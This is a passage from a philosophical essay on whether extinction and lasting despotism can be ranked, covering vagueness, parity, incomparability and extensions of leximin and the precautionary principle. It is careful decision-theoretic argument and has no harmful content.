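- E is not better than D, because E would then be better than D− as well.
- E and D are not equally good, because D+ would then be better than E.

The argument now depends only on two judgements about slightly altered despotisms and on transitivity. This version helps against someone who suspects that we secretly rank E just above D, since E would then clearly be better than D−. It doesn't help against someone who thinks our judgement is too coarse to detect small differences in either direction.

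### Reasons that pull against each other

Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010), in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument*, accept that there might be reasons to believe each premise, but argue that these reasons conflict and so don't support the premises taken together. Similarly, if one witness places a suspect in Paris at noon and another places him in Rome, we have some reason to believe each witness, but no reason to believe that he was in both cities.

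Their target is the version of the argument about preferences, which aims to show that a rational person can have no preference between two options without being indifferent. A similar conflict could affect the version about catastrophes. One reason to accept premise 2, that neither E nor D is better, is that they seem about equally terrible. But that is also a reason to think they are tied, and therefore to doubt premise 3, because if they are tied, the better rations make D+ better than E.

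The argument needs support for premise 2 that does not also suggest a tie. The lack of any rate for trading survival against freedom might provide this support, because it is a reason to deny both that one outcome is better and that the two are equal. Erik Carlson gives a more general reply in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), arguing that modifying one premise avoids the conflict.

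### Telling ties from unranked pairs

If the judgements in a particular case are reliable, small improvements can help show which relation holds between any two outcomes A and B, provided that we try more than one. The table gives the expected results.

| How A and B compare | Improve A slightly | Improve B slightly | Improve A greatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | A better | B better | A better |
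| Near-tie, with B slightly better | B may still be better | B better | A better |
| Unranked | Usually neither better | Usually neither better | A may be better |

If a single improvement makes one outcome better than the other, that does not prove the two were tied. Suppose the war involves ten more painful deaths than extinction through AI, and we have overlooked the difference. If we spare twenty people a painful death in the war, it becomes the better outcome, just as it would if the two had been exactly tied. If we spare only one, the war is still worse. To establish a tie, we need to know that any improvement to either outcome, however small, would make it the better one.

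However, one improvement can be enough to rule out a tie. If D+ is better than D but not better than E, then E and D are not tied. To tell whether the pair is unranked or a near-tie, we also need the test with D−, which checks whether E was slightly better than D all along.

A large improvement to one of two unranked outcomes can still make it better than the other. Suppose the despotism feeds everyone properly, closes its prisons, allows free speech and then holds elections. It is now a free society with a long future, which is clearly better than extinction for anyone who values survival and freedom. Changes in the other direction could make the regime clearly worse than extinction. But more food alone may never make it clearly better, because there is only so much hunger to relieve and the regime's subjects would still not be free.

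Two extinctions in the same year can also be unranked. Suppose the AI preserves a complete archive of human art and kills every other animal, while the war destroys the art and spares the great apes. Someone who values both art and animal life may think neither outcome is better. Adding one minor painting to the archive would improve the first outcome slightly, but the improved outcome might still not be better than the second. If so, the two extinctions are not tied, even though they kill the same people at the same time.

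### What indeterminacy does to the argument

The most influential doubts about the argument concern what an apparent gap in comparability consists of. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by the vagueness of "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as", because the pattern of judgements it picks out is compatible with either. His thesis, *Comparing values*, makes the same point.

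Suppose D has a value of −98 and D+ a value of −97. The value of E depends on how much survival matters compared with freedom, and acceptable ways of making that comparison precise can give E any value from −100 to −95.

| Value of E | Resulting order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| −99 | D+, D, E |
| −98 | D+, then D and E tied |
| −97.5 | D+, E, D |
| −96 | E, D+, D |

Each row is a complete and transitive ranking, and D+ is better than D in all of them. But the rows disagree about whether E is better than D and whether D+ is better than E, so neither question has a determinate answer. A person who noticed this could correctly say that it is not *determinate* that either E or D is better. They might well go further and say that neither is better and that D+ is not better than E, but the first claim is true only in the second row, where D+ is better than E.

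Gustafsson (2013), in *Indeterminacy and the Small-Improvement Argument*, agrees that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, and he defends this view against two objections from Chang. But he rejects Espinoza's objection, which he takes to rest on the mere possibility of evaluative indeterminacy. If the premises are true as stated, it follows that E and D are neither equal nor ranked. A critic who appeals to vagueness must therefore cast doubt on the premises, for example by arguing that "neither E nor D is better" is indeterminate rather than true.

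We can restate the argument to allow for this possibility. Suppose it is determinate that D+ is better than D, but not determinate that D+ is better than E. If E and D were determinately equal, transitivity would make D+ determinately better than E. So E and D are not determinately equal.

At most, the argument gives someone who accepts its premises a good reason not to treat extinction and despotism as an exact tie, and so not to apply leximin's tie-break to them. It leaves open whether the two are incomparable, on a par, or only vaguely ranked. The case against an exact tie also requires that our hesitation about D+ be more than ignorance of a definite ranking.

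## Vagueness, parity and incomparability as rival explanations

Philosophers who accept that some pairs of outcomes are unranked disagree about whether the explanation is vagueness, parity or incomparability.

As before, E is extinction, D is a lasting global despotism, and D+ is the same despotism with slightly better rations. Assume that someone who values both survival and freedom knows all the facts, has thought hard, and still cannot rank E against D or D+.

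### Broome's standard configuration

The philosopher John Broome is the best-known defender of the vagueness view. His latest defence of it appears in Andersson and Herlitz's 2022 collection, *Value Incommensurability*. Broome compares one fixed item with a series of others ordered from worst to best, an arrangement philosophers call the standard configuration.

In the case of catastrophes, we can compare extinction with 101 despotisms, numbered 0 to 100, each slightly milder than the one before. Regime 0 tortures everyone, while regime 100 is barely a despotism. We assume that regimes 0 to 30 are definitely worse than extinction and regimes 70 to 100 are definitely better. The regimes in between are neither definitely better, nor definitely worse, nor definitely equally bad.

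"Worse than extinction" and "better than extinction" each have their own borderline cases, and the two sets can be related in three ways.

| Arrangement | Borderline cases of "worse than extinction" | Borderline cases of "better than extinction" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 31–69 | 31–69 | Every regime in the middle is a borderline case of both |
| Overlapping | 31–59 | 41–69 | Regimes 60–69 are definitely not worse, but may or may not be better |
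| Separate | 31–40 | 60–69 | Regimes 41–59 are definitely not better, worse or equal |

Broome calls the gap in regimes 41–59 of the last row "hard" incommensurateness, because definitely none of the three usual relations holds there. He calls a gap "soft" if it consists only of borderline cases. He argues that when we compare how good things are, all incommensurateness is soft.

### The collapsing principle

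Broome's original argument, from the 1990s, relied on what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The idea is that this asymmetry is enough to make x better.

Applied to the line of despotisms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some regimes are definitely not better than extinction, not worse and not equally bad.
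2. This zone has vague edges. It is hard to believe that one regime is definitely unranked against extinction while the next, with one more trivial freedom, is definitely better.
3. So near the upper edge there is a regime, say number 65, that is definitely not worse than extinction, although it is indefinite whether it is better.
4. By the collapsing principle, regime 65 is better than extinction.
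5. That contradicts step 3, so there is no such zone.

The same reasoning rules out the overlapping arrangement, which also contains regimes that are definitely not worse but only doubtfully better, so only the matching arrangement remains. Elson's summary of the argument, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, is that vagueness and hard incommensurateness cannot both exist, and that it is implausible that there is no vagueness.

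The weak point is step 4. Erik Carlson imagines two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in everything that clearly makes someone good at philosophy. Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether that counts. Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, but it does not follow that Alf is.

Catastrophes can have the same structure. Suppose two extinctions are alike except that one leaves beautiful cities standing, with nobody to see them. If it is indeterminate whether unseen beauty has value, the one that leaves the cities is definitely not worse than the other, but it is indeterminate whether it is better or equally bad. Leximin is then awkward to apply, because it is indeterminate whether the two worst cases tie.

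Broome is more impressed by a counterexample from Luke Elson. Elson wants to spend his holidays in a large country and has no other preference, so all large countries are equally good for him, and all other countries are equally good but worse. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning implies that China is definitely better than France, and therefore that France is definitely not large.

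Johan Gustafsson objected in 2018 that this argument is invalid. As Broome understands the objection, something can definitely have more of a quality without definitely having it. For example, Andorra is definitely larger than Monaco but not definitely large. Broome answers that Elson's preference is a special case, because if we make "large" precise in a way that excludes France, France is no better than Ireland for Elson's purposes. Gustafsson rejects the collapsing principle anyway, and Broome accepts that Gustafsson's and Carlson's counterexamples are effective, though less conclusive than Elson's.

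Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that Elson's example does not refute a weaker principle, which implies only that x is definitely *at least as good as* y. This principle fits Alf and Beth too, and it would still rule out hard incommensurateness. But Broome sees no reason to believe the weaker principle once the original has failed. Someone who thinks that regime 65 lies on a vague border between being better than extinction and being unranked against it would deny that the regime is definitely at least as good as extinction.

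Broome now concedes that the collapsing principle is not always true, though he still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases. This weaker claim does not settle how catastrophes compare, because the example of the empty cities suggests that such comparisons can be exceptions.

### Many ways to make "worse" precise

Broome's restatement relies instead on supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine set out in 1975. A vague word has many *sharpenings*, which are admissible ways of making it precise. One sharpening of "bald" might draw the line at 10,000 hairs and another at 10,001. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise.

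Elson traces the vagueness in comparisons that involve several values to the "exchange rate" between them. In his example, a woman compares an expensive trip to see polar bears with a cheap beach holiday, and it is vague how much price matters compared with adventure. A similar model works for catastrophes. Suppose extinction (E) loses 100 units of survival, D loses 60 units of freedom, and each unit of survival is worth α units of freedom, where any α from 0.5 to 0.7 is admissible. Then the value of E is −100α and that of D is −60.

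At α = 0.5, extinction has a value of −50 and is better than the despotism, but at α = 0.7 its value is −70 and it is worse. So it is indeterminate which of the two is worse. On every sharpening, extinction is worse than a milder regime that loses only 45 units of freedom and better than a harsher one that loses 75. Extinction and the despotism tie only if α is exactly 0.6. This helps to explain why definite ties are so rare between outcomes that differ in kind. As Elson observes, the exchange rate and everything it applies to would have to be precise, and the two sides would have to balance.

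Supervaluationism implies that the statement "E is worse, D is worse, or they are equally bad" is definitely true, even though none of its three parts is definitely true. This is because every sharpening makes one of the parts true, but not always the same one. Critics object that an "or" statement can be true only if one of its parts is true. Supervaluationists accept this odd result, just as they accept that a borderline bald man is either bald or not bald. They also need to explain which sharpenings are admissible, since a sharp cut-off at α = 0.5 is hard to justify.

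Broome thinks that vagueness better explains the middle of the line. Intuitively, as the regimes become milder, they come closer to being better than extinction. The same happens in the model. D is better than extinction whenever α is above 0.6, which is half of the admissible range, and D+, which loses 59 units, is better whenever α is above 0.59, which is 55 percent of the range. In a zone of hard incommensurateness, by contrast, every regime has the same status, because each is definitely not better than extinction and definitely not worse. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, because a defender of hard incommensurateness might find some other source of gradation.

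He puts more weight on a puzzle about successive choices. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The student turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain and stays. The next day only a more dangerous journey is available, and he takes it. He ends up with a worse journey than the one he refused, though neither choice seemed wrong when he made it.

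A government could do something similar. Suppose it chooses a policy whose worst case is E over one whose worst case is D+. Later the alternative deteriorates, so that its worst case is D, and the government switches to it. It now risks D when it could have risked D+. On the supervaluationist model, the government has definitely made a mistake. If α is above 0.59, D+ was better than E and the first choice was wrong. If α is below 0.6, E is better than D and the second choice was wrong. Every admissible α meets at least one of these conditions, but it is indeterminate which choice was the mistake.

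If the incommensurateness were hard, each choice would have been definitely permissible on its own. Broome examines several ways to find a mistake anyway and thinks none is satisfactory. Vagueness does explain the mistake, if there was one.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists, by contrast, think that every borderline claim is either true or false, but that we cannot know which. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but we could not discover it by counting or reflection. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of this theory.

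An epistemicist can say that exactly one exchange rate between survival and freedom is correct. If it is 0.57, extinction has a value of −57, and both D at −60 and D+ at −59 are worse. The small-improvement argument then fails because one of its premises is false. On this view, we mistake our ignorance of the ranking for the absence of one, and unlike ordinary ignorance, this kind cannot be remedied.

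Epistemicism does not imply that every pair has a ranking. An epistemicist could believe in a zone of real incomparability with sharp edges that nobody can locate. But it is then unclear why we should believe in the zone. It was meant to explain why we cannot rank certain pairs, and unknowable boundaries already explain that.

There is also a more direct argument that at least some pairs that seem unranked have a ranking. Suppose that "tolerable" has a sharp but hidden boundary, and that two very different futures fall just on either side of it, one poor and free, the other rich and under constant surveillance. The tolerable one is better, though we could never tell which one it is. This does not settle how E compares with D, since both are presumably far below the boundary.

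Most people find epistemicism's hidden boundary hard to believe in. The theory implies that a single gram of bread can make a despotism better than extinction, and it is mysterious why it would be that gram and not the next. Epistemicists can reply that their rivals need sharp boundaries too. Supervaluationists need a first regime that is definitely better than extinction, and believers in parity need a last regime that is on a par with it. These rivals could say that their boundaries are also vague, but they would then have to explain this further vagueness. The reply makes epistemicism look less unusual, but not much easier to believe.

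### Chang's case against vagueness

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang argues that no form of vagueness explains hard comparisons between things that differ in kind. Her first argument is that an arbitrary decision can resolve a borderline case but not a hard comparison. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and there is nothing left to settle. But if we stipulate that a career in banking is better than one in interior design, how they compare remains open. Chang calls this the "resolutional remainder". It arises even when little is at stake. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled which is more beautiful.

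Similarly, an official could declare that extinction counts as worse than despotism, and we could still ask whether it is. But a vagueness theorist can accept this. Declaring a borderline man bald does not change his hair, and Chang herself has written that it is still indeterminate whether he is bald.

Elson also doubts that anything substantive remains open in her cases. Suppose two people know all the facts about Mozart and Michelangelo, and agree that neither artist is more creative than the other and that the artists are not equally creative. If one person still insists that creativity favours Mozart, he must think Mozart is more creative, which he has denied.

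Chang's second argument concerns the puzzle about successive choices. Suppose you choose design over banking, and then choose banking without the year-end bonus over design. You now have a worse career than you could have had. Broome thinks you must have made a mistake. Chang thinks you may have made none, because hard choices allow people to change direction in life, even when they lose something by it. She thinks any theory on which this is always a mistake is wrong about the purpose of hard choices.

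This is plausible for careers, where the person who changes direction also bears the loss. It is less plausible for the government that gives up D+ and later accepts D. 10¹⁶ people then get worse rations, though none of them made the choice, and the government's freedom to change its mind seems a poor justification for that. Chang's argument is therefore a weaker reason to reject vagueness when the outcomes are catastrophes.

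### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang proposes parity as a fourth way for things to be comparable, a basic relation that we cannot reduce to better, worse or equal. She suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity. Her main argument for parity, from 2002, uses a chain of small changes.

We can build such a chain from catastrophes. It starts with D, and each later regime inflicts one more second of severe pain a day on every subject than the one before. After 57,600 steps, the regime inflicts 16 hours of pain a day and is clearly worse than extinction. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) breaks Chang's argument into steps, which we can adapt as follows.

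1. Neither E nor D is better, and they are not equally bad.
2. E is comparable with the last regime in the chain, because that regime is worse.
3. Each regime differs from its neighbours only slightly and in a single respect.
4. If two very different outcomes are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. So E is comparable with the second-to-last regime, and with the one before that, and so on back to D.
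6. E and D are therefore comparable, but not as better, worse or equal. A fourth relation must hold between them.

With 10¹⁶ subjects who each live 80 years, one extra second of pain a day for each adds up to about 9 trillion years of pain. If that step seems too large, we can lengthen the chain and add the pain for one subject at a time. The argument works for a chain of any finite length, so long as it ends with a regime that is clearly worse than extinction.

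The argument depends on premise 4, which resembles a premise in a famous paradox. Someone with £1 is not rich, and an extra £1 cannot make someone rich who wasn't already. Repeating this step 999,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that someone with £1 million is not rich. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, and its fault lies somewhere in the use of a vague word. Chang anticipated the comparison and argued that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equal".

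Elson replies that this excludes only one way vagueness could undermine the argument. Suppose that E and D are incomparable, but the zone of incomparability has vague edges. Then there would be no exact second of pain at which the despotism becomes worse than extinction. Premise 4 would seem as compelling as the claim that £1 cannot make anyone rich, and would be just as unreliable.

If the zone instead has sharp edges, then at some point in the chain one second of pain makes the difference between incomparable and worse. Premise 4 rules this out, so anyone who believes in a sharp edge will reject the premise. The argument then depends entirely on the defense of premise 4, and the chain adds nothing to that defense. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is impossible. He also does not claim that the argument is certainly a sorites, since we know that millionaires are rich but do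 not know in the same way that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Chang replies that Elson has to treat "comparable" as vague while treating "better", "worse" and "equally good" as precise. She finds that implausible, because to be comparable is to stand in one of several such relations. But Elson's objection stands, because his account does not seem to require this. He describes cases on the border between being incomparable with Mozart and being worse than Mozart, and in those cases "worse" is vague too.

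Henrik Andersson raises the related objection that premise 4 begs the question. He argues that any difference, however large, might be made up of small differences in single respects, in which case anyone who accepts the premise has in effect already accepted that E and D are comparable. Chang replies that incomparable things also differ by many small steps, and that she applies the premise only to certain cases, such as Mozart and Michelangelo. This restriction makes the premise easier to accept, but someone who thinks E and D are incomparable can then deny that it applies to them.

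Chang similarly objects to Broome's line of options. She doubts that we can always arrange options so that each small change makes the next one better, because a change may introduce a new consideration or spoil a whole that depended on its parts. A slightly freer press, for example, might make a despotism more stable by showing its rulers where unrest is growing. Chang says she needs only one suitable chain to show that parity exists, whereas Broome needs one for every hard case.

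### Incomparability

Joseph Raz draws the simplest conclusion from the small-improvement argument, which is that two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and there is nothing more to say about how they compare. He thinks this happens mainly because our ways of weighting different criteria are incomplete. We have standards for judging survival and for judging freedom, but they do not rank every combination of the two.

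Raz treats incomplete weighting as distinct from vagueness, which he regards as a further source of indeterminacy. Elson replies that an incomplete weighting is most naturally understood as a vague exchange rate. The difference affects the claim that E is worse than D, which is false if no rate exists beyond what our standards settle, but neither true nor false if several rates are admissible.

Raz also thinks that refusing to compare certain things is part of valuing them. Someone who would put a price on time with their spouse has misunderstood marriage. People might feel the same about putting a price on humanity's survival. But this is a reason not to trade survival for something else. It does not show that neither of two catastrophes is worse, and it is little help to a government that must risk one or the other.

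Anyone who believes in incomparability must explain why extinction is comparable with a regime of constant torture but not with D. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's conditions for incomparability suggest an answer. As Andersson and Herlitz report them, two goods must meet a standard in very different ways, neither way can be categorically superior, and the goods must not differ grossly in how well each does in its own way. Constant torture violates the last condition because it is a gross difference, unlike a slightly smaller ration.

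Elson's main objection is that incomparability is unnecessary. We already know that words such as "rich" and "cowardly" are vague, and vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about unranked pairs. To his knowledge, nobody thinks that incomparability occurs outside comparisons of value, so those who believe in it need to explain why value is different. Believers in parity need to do the same. Chang suggests that parity may also occur in ordinary comparisons, since a bicycle and a wooden stud might be on a par in bulkiness. But bulkiness is also vague, so the example does not clearly favour parity.

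### Imprecise equality

Derek Parfit thought that some things are only roughly comparable. In his version of the small-improvement argument, a poet and a novelist compete for a literary prize, and a slightly better poet need not be better than the novelist. He described the first poet and the novelist as roughly equal and, later, as imprecisely equally good.

Parfit denied that this imprecision comes from vague concepts or ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". The encyclopedia adds that he also refused to identify it with vagueness in the world itself, which makes it hard to say what it is. Chang interprets rough equality as one thing being better than the other by no measurable amount, an interpretation that makes it quite different from parity. Others may see little difference between the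 two.

Imprecise equality is not a near-tie, because even a considerable improvement to D might leave D imprecisely equal to E. It is also not the exact tie that leximin's tie-break requires.

### Rabinowicz's model of permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains these relations in terms of what people may rationally prefer. One outcome is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two outcomes are on a par if people may rationally prefer either one to the other.

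Someone who compares E and D might prefer E, prefer D, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, and any combination of them could be, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between E and D.

| Permissible attitudes to E and D | Relation |
|---|---|
| Only preferring E | E is better |
| Only preferring D | D is better |
| Only indifference | Equally good |
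| Preferring E and preferring D, among others | On a par |
| Only having no ranking attitude | Incomparable |

The model makes parity much less mysterious, because it shows how two things can be comparable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. It also fits the small-improvement argument. Everyone must prefer D+ to D, but people who place different weights on survival may rank extinction (E) above both, below both or between them. So E is on a par with both D and D+.

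These permissible rankings look very much like the supervaluationist's sharpenings. When they rank D and E differently, the supervaluationist concludes that it is neither true nor false that D is better than E, while Rabinowicz concludes that it is false, because nobody is required to prefer D. The same set of rankings can be used either way, so the model shows that parity is coherent but not that any particular pair is on a par.

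Broome's objection concerns successive choices. Rabinowicz holds that permissible preferences cannot form a cycle, so a government that must prefer D+ to D may not also prefer E to D+ and D to E. Broome asks why cycles are impermissible. If the reason is that cyclic preferences lead people to trade down to something worse, the ban on cycles assumes that trading down is a mistake and cannot explain why it is one. Rabinowicz also argues that preferring one thing to another means favouring it more strongly, and that degrees of favouring cannot form a cycle. But as Broome replies, the government could have changed, between the two choices, how strongly it favours each outcome, and it is hard to show that nobody may ever do that.

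The model also needs an independent account of which preferences are permissible, because it can clearly represent disputes about this but cannot settle them. Believers in the total view would say that everyone must prefer the outcome with more total welfare, so for them E and D would almost never be on a par. Someone who thinks that reasonable people can weigh survival and freedom differently would disagree.

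### What the chooser faces

Suppose a government must choose between two options whose worst cases are E and D. If epistemicism is true and the ranking is complete, there is probably a right answer under maximin, because an exact tie would be a coincidence. The government may choose wrongly and have no way to find out. It can at most judge how likely each answer is to be right, as it would with any other fact it could not check.

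If supervaluationism is true, each option is right on some sharpenings and wrong on others. Broome concludes that when the vagueness matches, neither choice is definitely permissible, although one may be more nearly permissible than the other. In the model above, choosing to risk D is right on half of the admissible exchange rates, and this share rises as the despotism becomes milder. Elson mentions the more permissive idea that one may choose either of two incommensurate options, but notes that a series of such choices can lead to something worse than one started with.

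If E and D are on a par or incomparable, it is a fact that neither is worse. A rule that forbids choosing an option with a worse worst case then forbids neither, and the government may choose either. Chang thinks that people who face options on a par can *commit* to one and so create a new reason in its favour, or *drift* into one for reasons they already had. If a government committed itself to humanity's survival in this way, that could give it a reason to avoid the option that risks extinction. But extinction would not become a worse outcome for anyone, so maximin's ranking of the worst cases would not change. If E and D are incomparable, the government has no comparison of them to act on and must look for its reasons elsewhere.

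None of these explanations makes E and D a definite tie. On the supervaluationist model, leximin would compare the second-worst outcomes only if the exchange rate were exactly 0.6. At every other admissible rate, it would rank the options by their worst cases alone. If E and D are on a par or incomparable, leximin does not rank the options.

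## Choosing when the worst outcomes cannot be ranked

A government that cannot rank extinction against a lasting despotism may still have to choose between plans that risk them. Leximin gives no answer if the two outcomes are unranked, whether because of vagueness, parity or incomparability. Several other rules do give an answer, but they permit different plans.

### Plans with no single worst outcome

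Suppose a plan could lead to E, to D or to a good future. E and D are both *minimal* outcomes, because no outcome of the plan is worse than either. But the plan has no single worst case, so we cannot use maximin to evaluate it.

Leximin requires ranking all of a plan's outcomes from worst to best. Suppose a plan leads to E, D and D+ in three different states, where D+ is again the despotism with slightly better rations. D ranks below D+, but E could be placed below both, between them or above both. The second-worst outcome would then be D, E or D+ respectively, so there is no definite one to compare with another plan's.

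The difficulty remains even if each plan has a single worst outcome. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Worst outcome | Second-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | D+ | −40 |
| B | E | −30 |
| C | D | −20 |

Assume that all the numbered outcomes are better than all three catastrophes. We can then order each plan's own outcomes, but we can't rank B's worst outcome against the other two catastrophes.

### Treating unranked outcomes as tied

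The simplest way to extend leximin is to treat unranked worst cases as if they were tied and compare the second-worst outcomes. Between B and C, the worst cases E and D are unranked, so the rule picks C because its second-worst outcome, −20, is better than B's, −30. Between A and B, the worst cases D+ and E are unranked, so the rule picks B because −30 is better than A's −40. But between A and C, D+ is better than D, so the rule picks A.

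The rule therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A government that followed it could become a money pump, paying to swap A for B, B for C, and then C for A again.

The rule also cannot choose consistently from all three plans. If it picks A, it violates contraction consistency, because it no longer permits A once we remove C and leave only A and B. The same problem arises if it picks B and we remove A, or if it picks C and we remove B.

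The cycle arises because the rule treats unranked outcomes as tied without giving them the transitivity of real ties. If E really tied with both D and D+, then D and D+ would tie with each other, and C would win every comparison for its better second-worst outcome. (Treating nearly equal worst cases as tied can also produce cycles.)

### Applying leximin to every completion

Another approach is to fill the gaps in the ranking in every permissible way and see which option leximin selects each time. Each completed ranking has to keep D+ above D and the numbered outcomes above all three catastrophes, which leaves five places for E.

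| Catastrophes from best to worst | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|
| E, D+, D | B |
| E and D+ tied, then D | B, for its better second-worst outcome |
| D+, E, D | A |
| D+, then D and E tied | A |
| D+, D, E | A |

C isn't best on any completion, because A's worst case is better than C's on all of them. So a rule that permits any option that is best on at least one completion permits A and B but forbids C, even though C has the best second-worst outcome, which was enough to put it in the cycle.

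A wins on three of the five completions and B on two, but this is not a reason to favour A, because nothing makes the completions equally plausible. In the earlier model, one unit of survival is worth α units of freedom, and any α from 0.5 to 0.7 is admissible. B wins if α is 0.59 or less, and A wins if α is higher.

A complete ranking guarantees that if two options are both permitted, adding more options rules out both or neither. The rule gives up this guarantee. It permits both B and C when they are the only options, because B wins if E is better than D, and C wins if D is at least as good as E. Adding A rules out C but not B.

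### Unbeaten, or best on some ranking

*Maximality* is a more permissive rule that allows any plan that no other plan beats. One plan beats another if leximin ranks it higher on every admissible ranking of the outcomes. Some methods for decisions with several criteria use a similar test. They count one option as "necessarily preferred" to another when every ranking that fits a person's known preferences puts the first option higher (Cailloux and Destercke 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*).

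For A, B and C, maximality gives the same answer as the previous rule, because A beats C and no other pair has a winner. The two rules can differ if only some completions are admissible. Suppose the admissible completions are those generated by an α between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose also that a third catastrophe, F, such as a war that kills much of humanity and leaves the rest under a harsh regime, loses 50 units of survival and 31 of freedom. Extinction still loses 100 units of survival, and the despotism 60 units of freedom.

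| α | Value of E | Value of F | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50 | −56 | −60 |
| 0.6 | −60 | −61 | −60 |
| 0.7 | −70 | −66 | −60 |

F is better than E only if α is above 0.62, and better than D only if α is below 0.58, so it is never better than both. If three plans have E, F and D as their worst cases, maximality permits all three. It permits the plan that risks F because neither of the other plans is better at every rate. The stricter rule forbids that plan because it is not best at any rate.

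Stewart gives an abstract example of the same kind. One admissible ranking puts X first, Y second and Z third, and the other reverses the order. Y is incomparable with both X and Z, but it isn't first on either ranking.

Which rule is more plausible depends partly on why the outcomes are unranked. If α has a correct value that nobody can find, a government that risks F has certainly chosen a plan with a worse worst case than another available plan. On the supervaluationist view, it is also definitely true that some other plan was better, although it is indeterminate which one. But if the catastrophes are on a par or incomparable, there may be no correct α, and a government that risks F can say that neither alternative was better.

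Oddly, the stricter rule permits the plan that risks F when the only alternative risks E, and when the only alternative risks D, but not when both alternatives are available. What it permits from a larger set therefore does not depend only on comparisons between pairs. As Stewart explains, when choices do depend only on such comparisons, an option that can be chosen from each of two sets can also be chosen from the two combined, a condition this rule violates.

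### Path independence

Governments often choose in stages. One committee might draw up a shortlist of energy policies and another a shortlist of defence policies, before ministers choose from the survivors. *Path independence* requires that the final choice not depend on how the options are divided up. If C(S) is the set of options that a rule permits from S, then for any two sets S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

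The rule that treats unranked outcomes as tied fails this test. If we compare A with B first, B wins but then loses to C, so C is the final winner. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with A and C makes it B. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide which plan wins.

Leximin applied to every completion passes this test. If A and B form the first group, both survive, and C is eliminated at the next stage. If B and C form the first group, both survive, and A then eliminates C. If A and C form the first group, only A survives to join B. The final choice is A or B in each case.

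Path independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions together. One is contraction consistency. The other, due to the mathematician Mark Aizerman, is that removing options the rule has rejected doesn't make other rejected options permissible.

Stewart uses a theorem by Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski to connect path independence with incomplete rankings. Every path-independent rule over a finite set of options has a corresponding set of complete and transitive rankings, and the rule permits exactly the options that are best on at least one of them. Stewart suggests interpreting these rankings as rival but permissible ways of trading one value against another.

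The theorem makes it less arbitrary to choose by a set of rankings, since anyone who accepts path independence is committed to choosing as if they had such a set. But it does not identify the rankings. Maximality is also path-independent as long as "beats" is transitive, so it can be represented as choosing by a larger set of rankings, at least one of which puts F's plan first. Path independence therefore rules out treating unranked outcomes as tied, but it doesn't decide between the other two rules.

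### Peterson's impossibility results

Unlike maximin, some versions of the precautionary principle compare how likely the options are to end in catastrophe. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves two theorems, each showing that a formal version of the principle conflicts with other requirements on rational choice. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to pass a cut-off, so despotism can count as fatal even if it kills few people.

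The first theorem concerns the principle that one option is better than another if it is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and equally good if it is equally likely to. This principle conflicts with *covariance*, which requires that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely.

For example, suppose two plans each have a 10 percent chance of ending in despotism and are otherwise the same. The first has a 9 percent chance of D+, the milder despotism, and a 1 percent chance of D, while the second has a 1 percent chance of D+ and a 9 percent chance of D. Under the precautionary principle, the plans are equally good, because each has a 10 percent chance of a fatal outcome. Under Covariance, the first plan is better, because any despotism it leads to is more likely to be the milder one.

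Peterson's second theorem uses a weaker precautionary principle. It favours the option with the lower likelihood of a fatal outcome only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. This principle conflicts with what Peterson calls the *Archimedean condition*. Under this condition, if we make a good outcome less likely and a merely fair one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for the loss.

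*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) illustrates the condition with numbers adapted from the philosopher Daniel Steel. One gamble gives a 25 percent chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Another gives the same outcomes chances of 15, 35, 35 and 15 percent, respectively. Both have an expected value of zero, so the lower chance of −10 exactly offsets the lower chance of +10. But if −10 is fatal, and a 25 percent chance is sufficiently higher than a 15 percent chance, the precautionary principle requires us to prefer the second gamble.

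### Does incommensurability rescue the precautionary principle?

Boyer-Kassem replies that the Archimedean condition begs the question. Peterson describes the idea behind the precautionary principle as being that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if we must give up enormous benefits. Boyer-Kassem infers that fatal and nonfatal outcomes are incommensurable, whereas the Archimedean condition assumes that we can trade one against the other.

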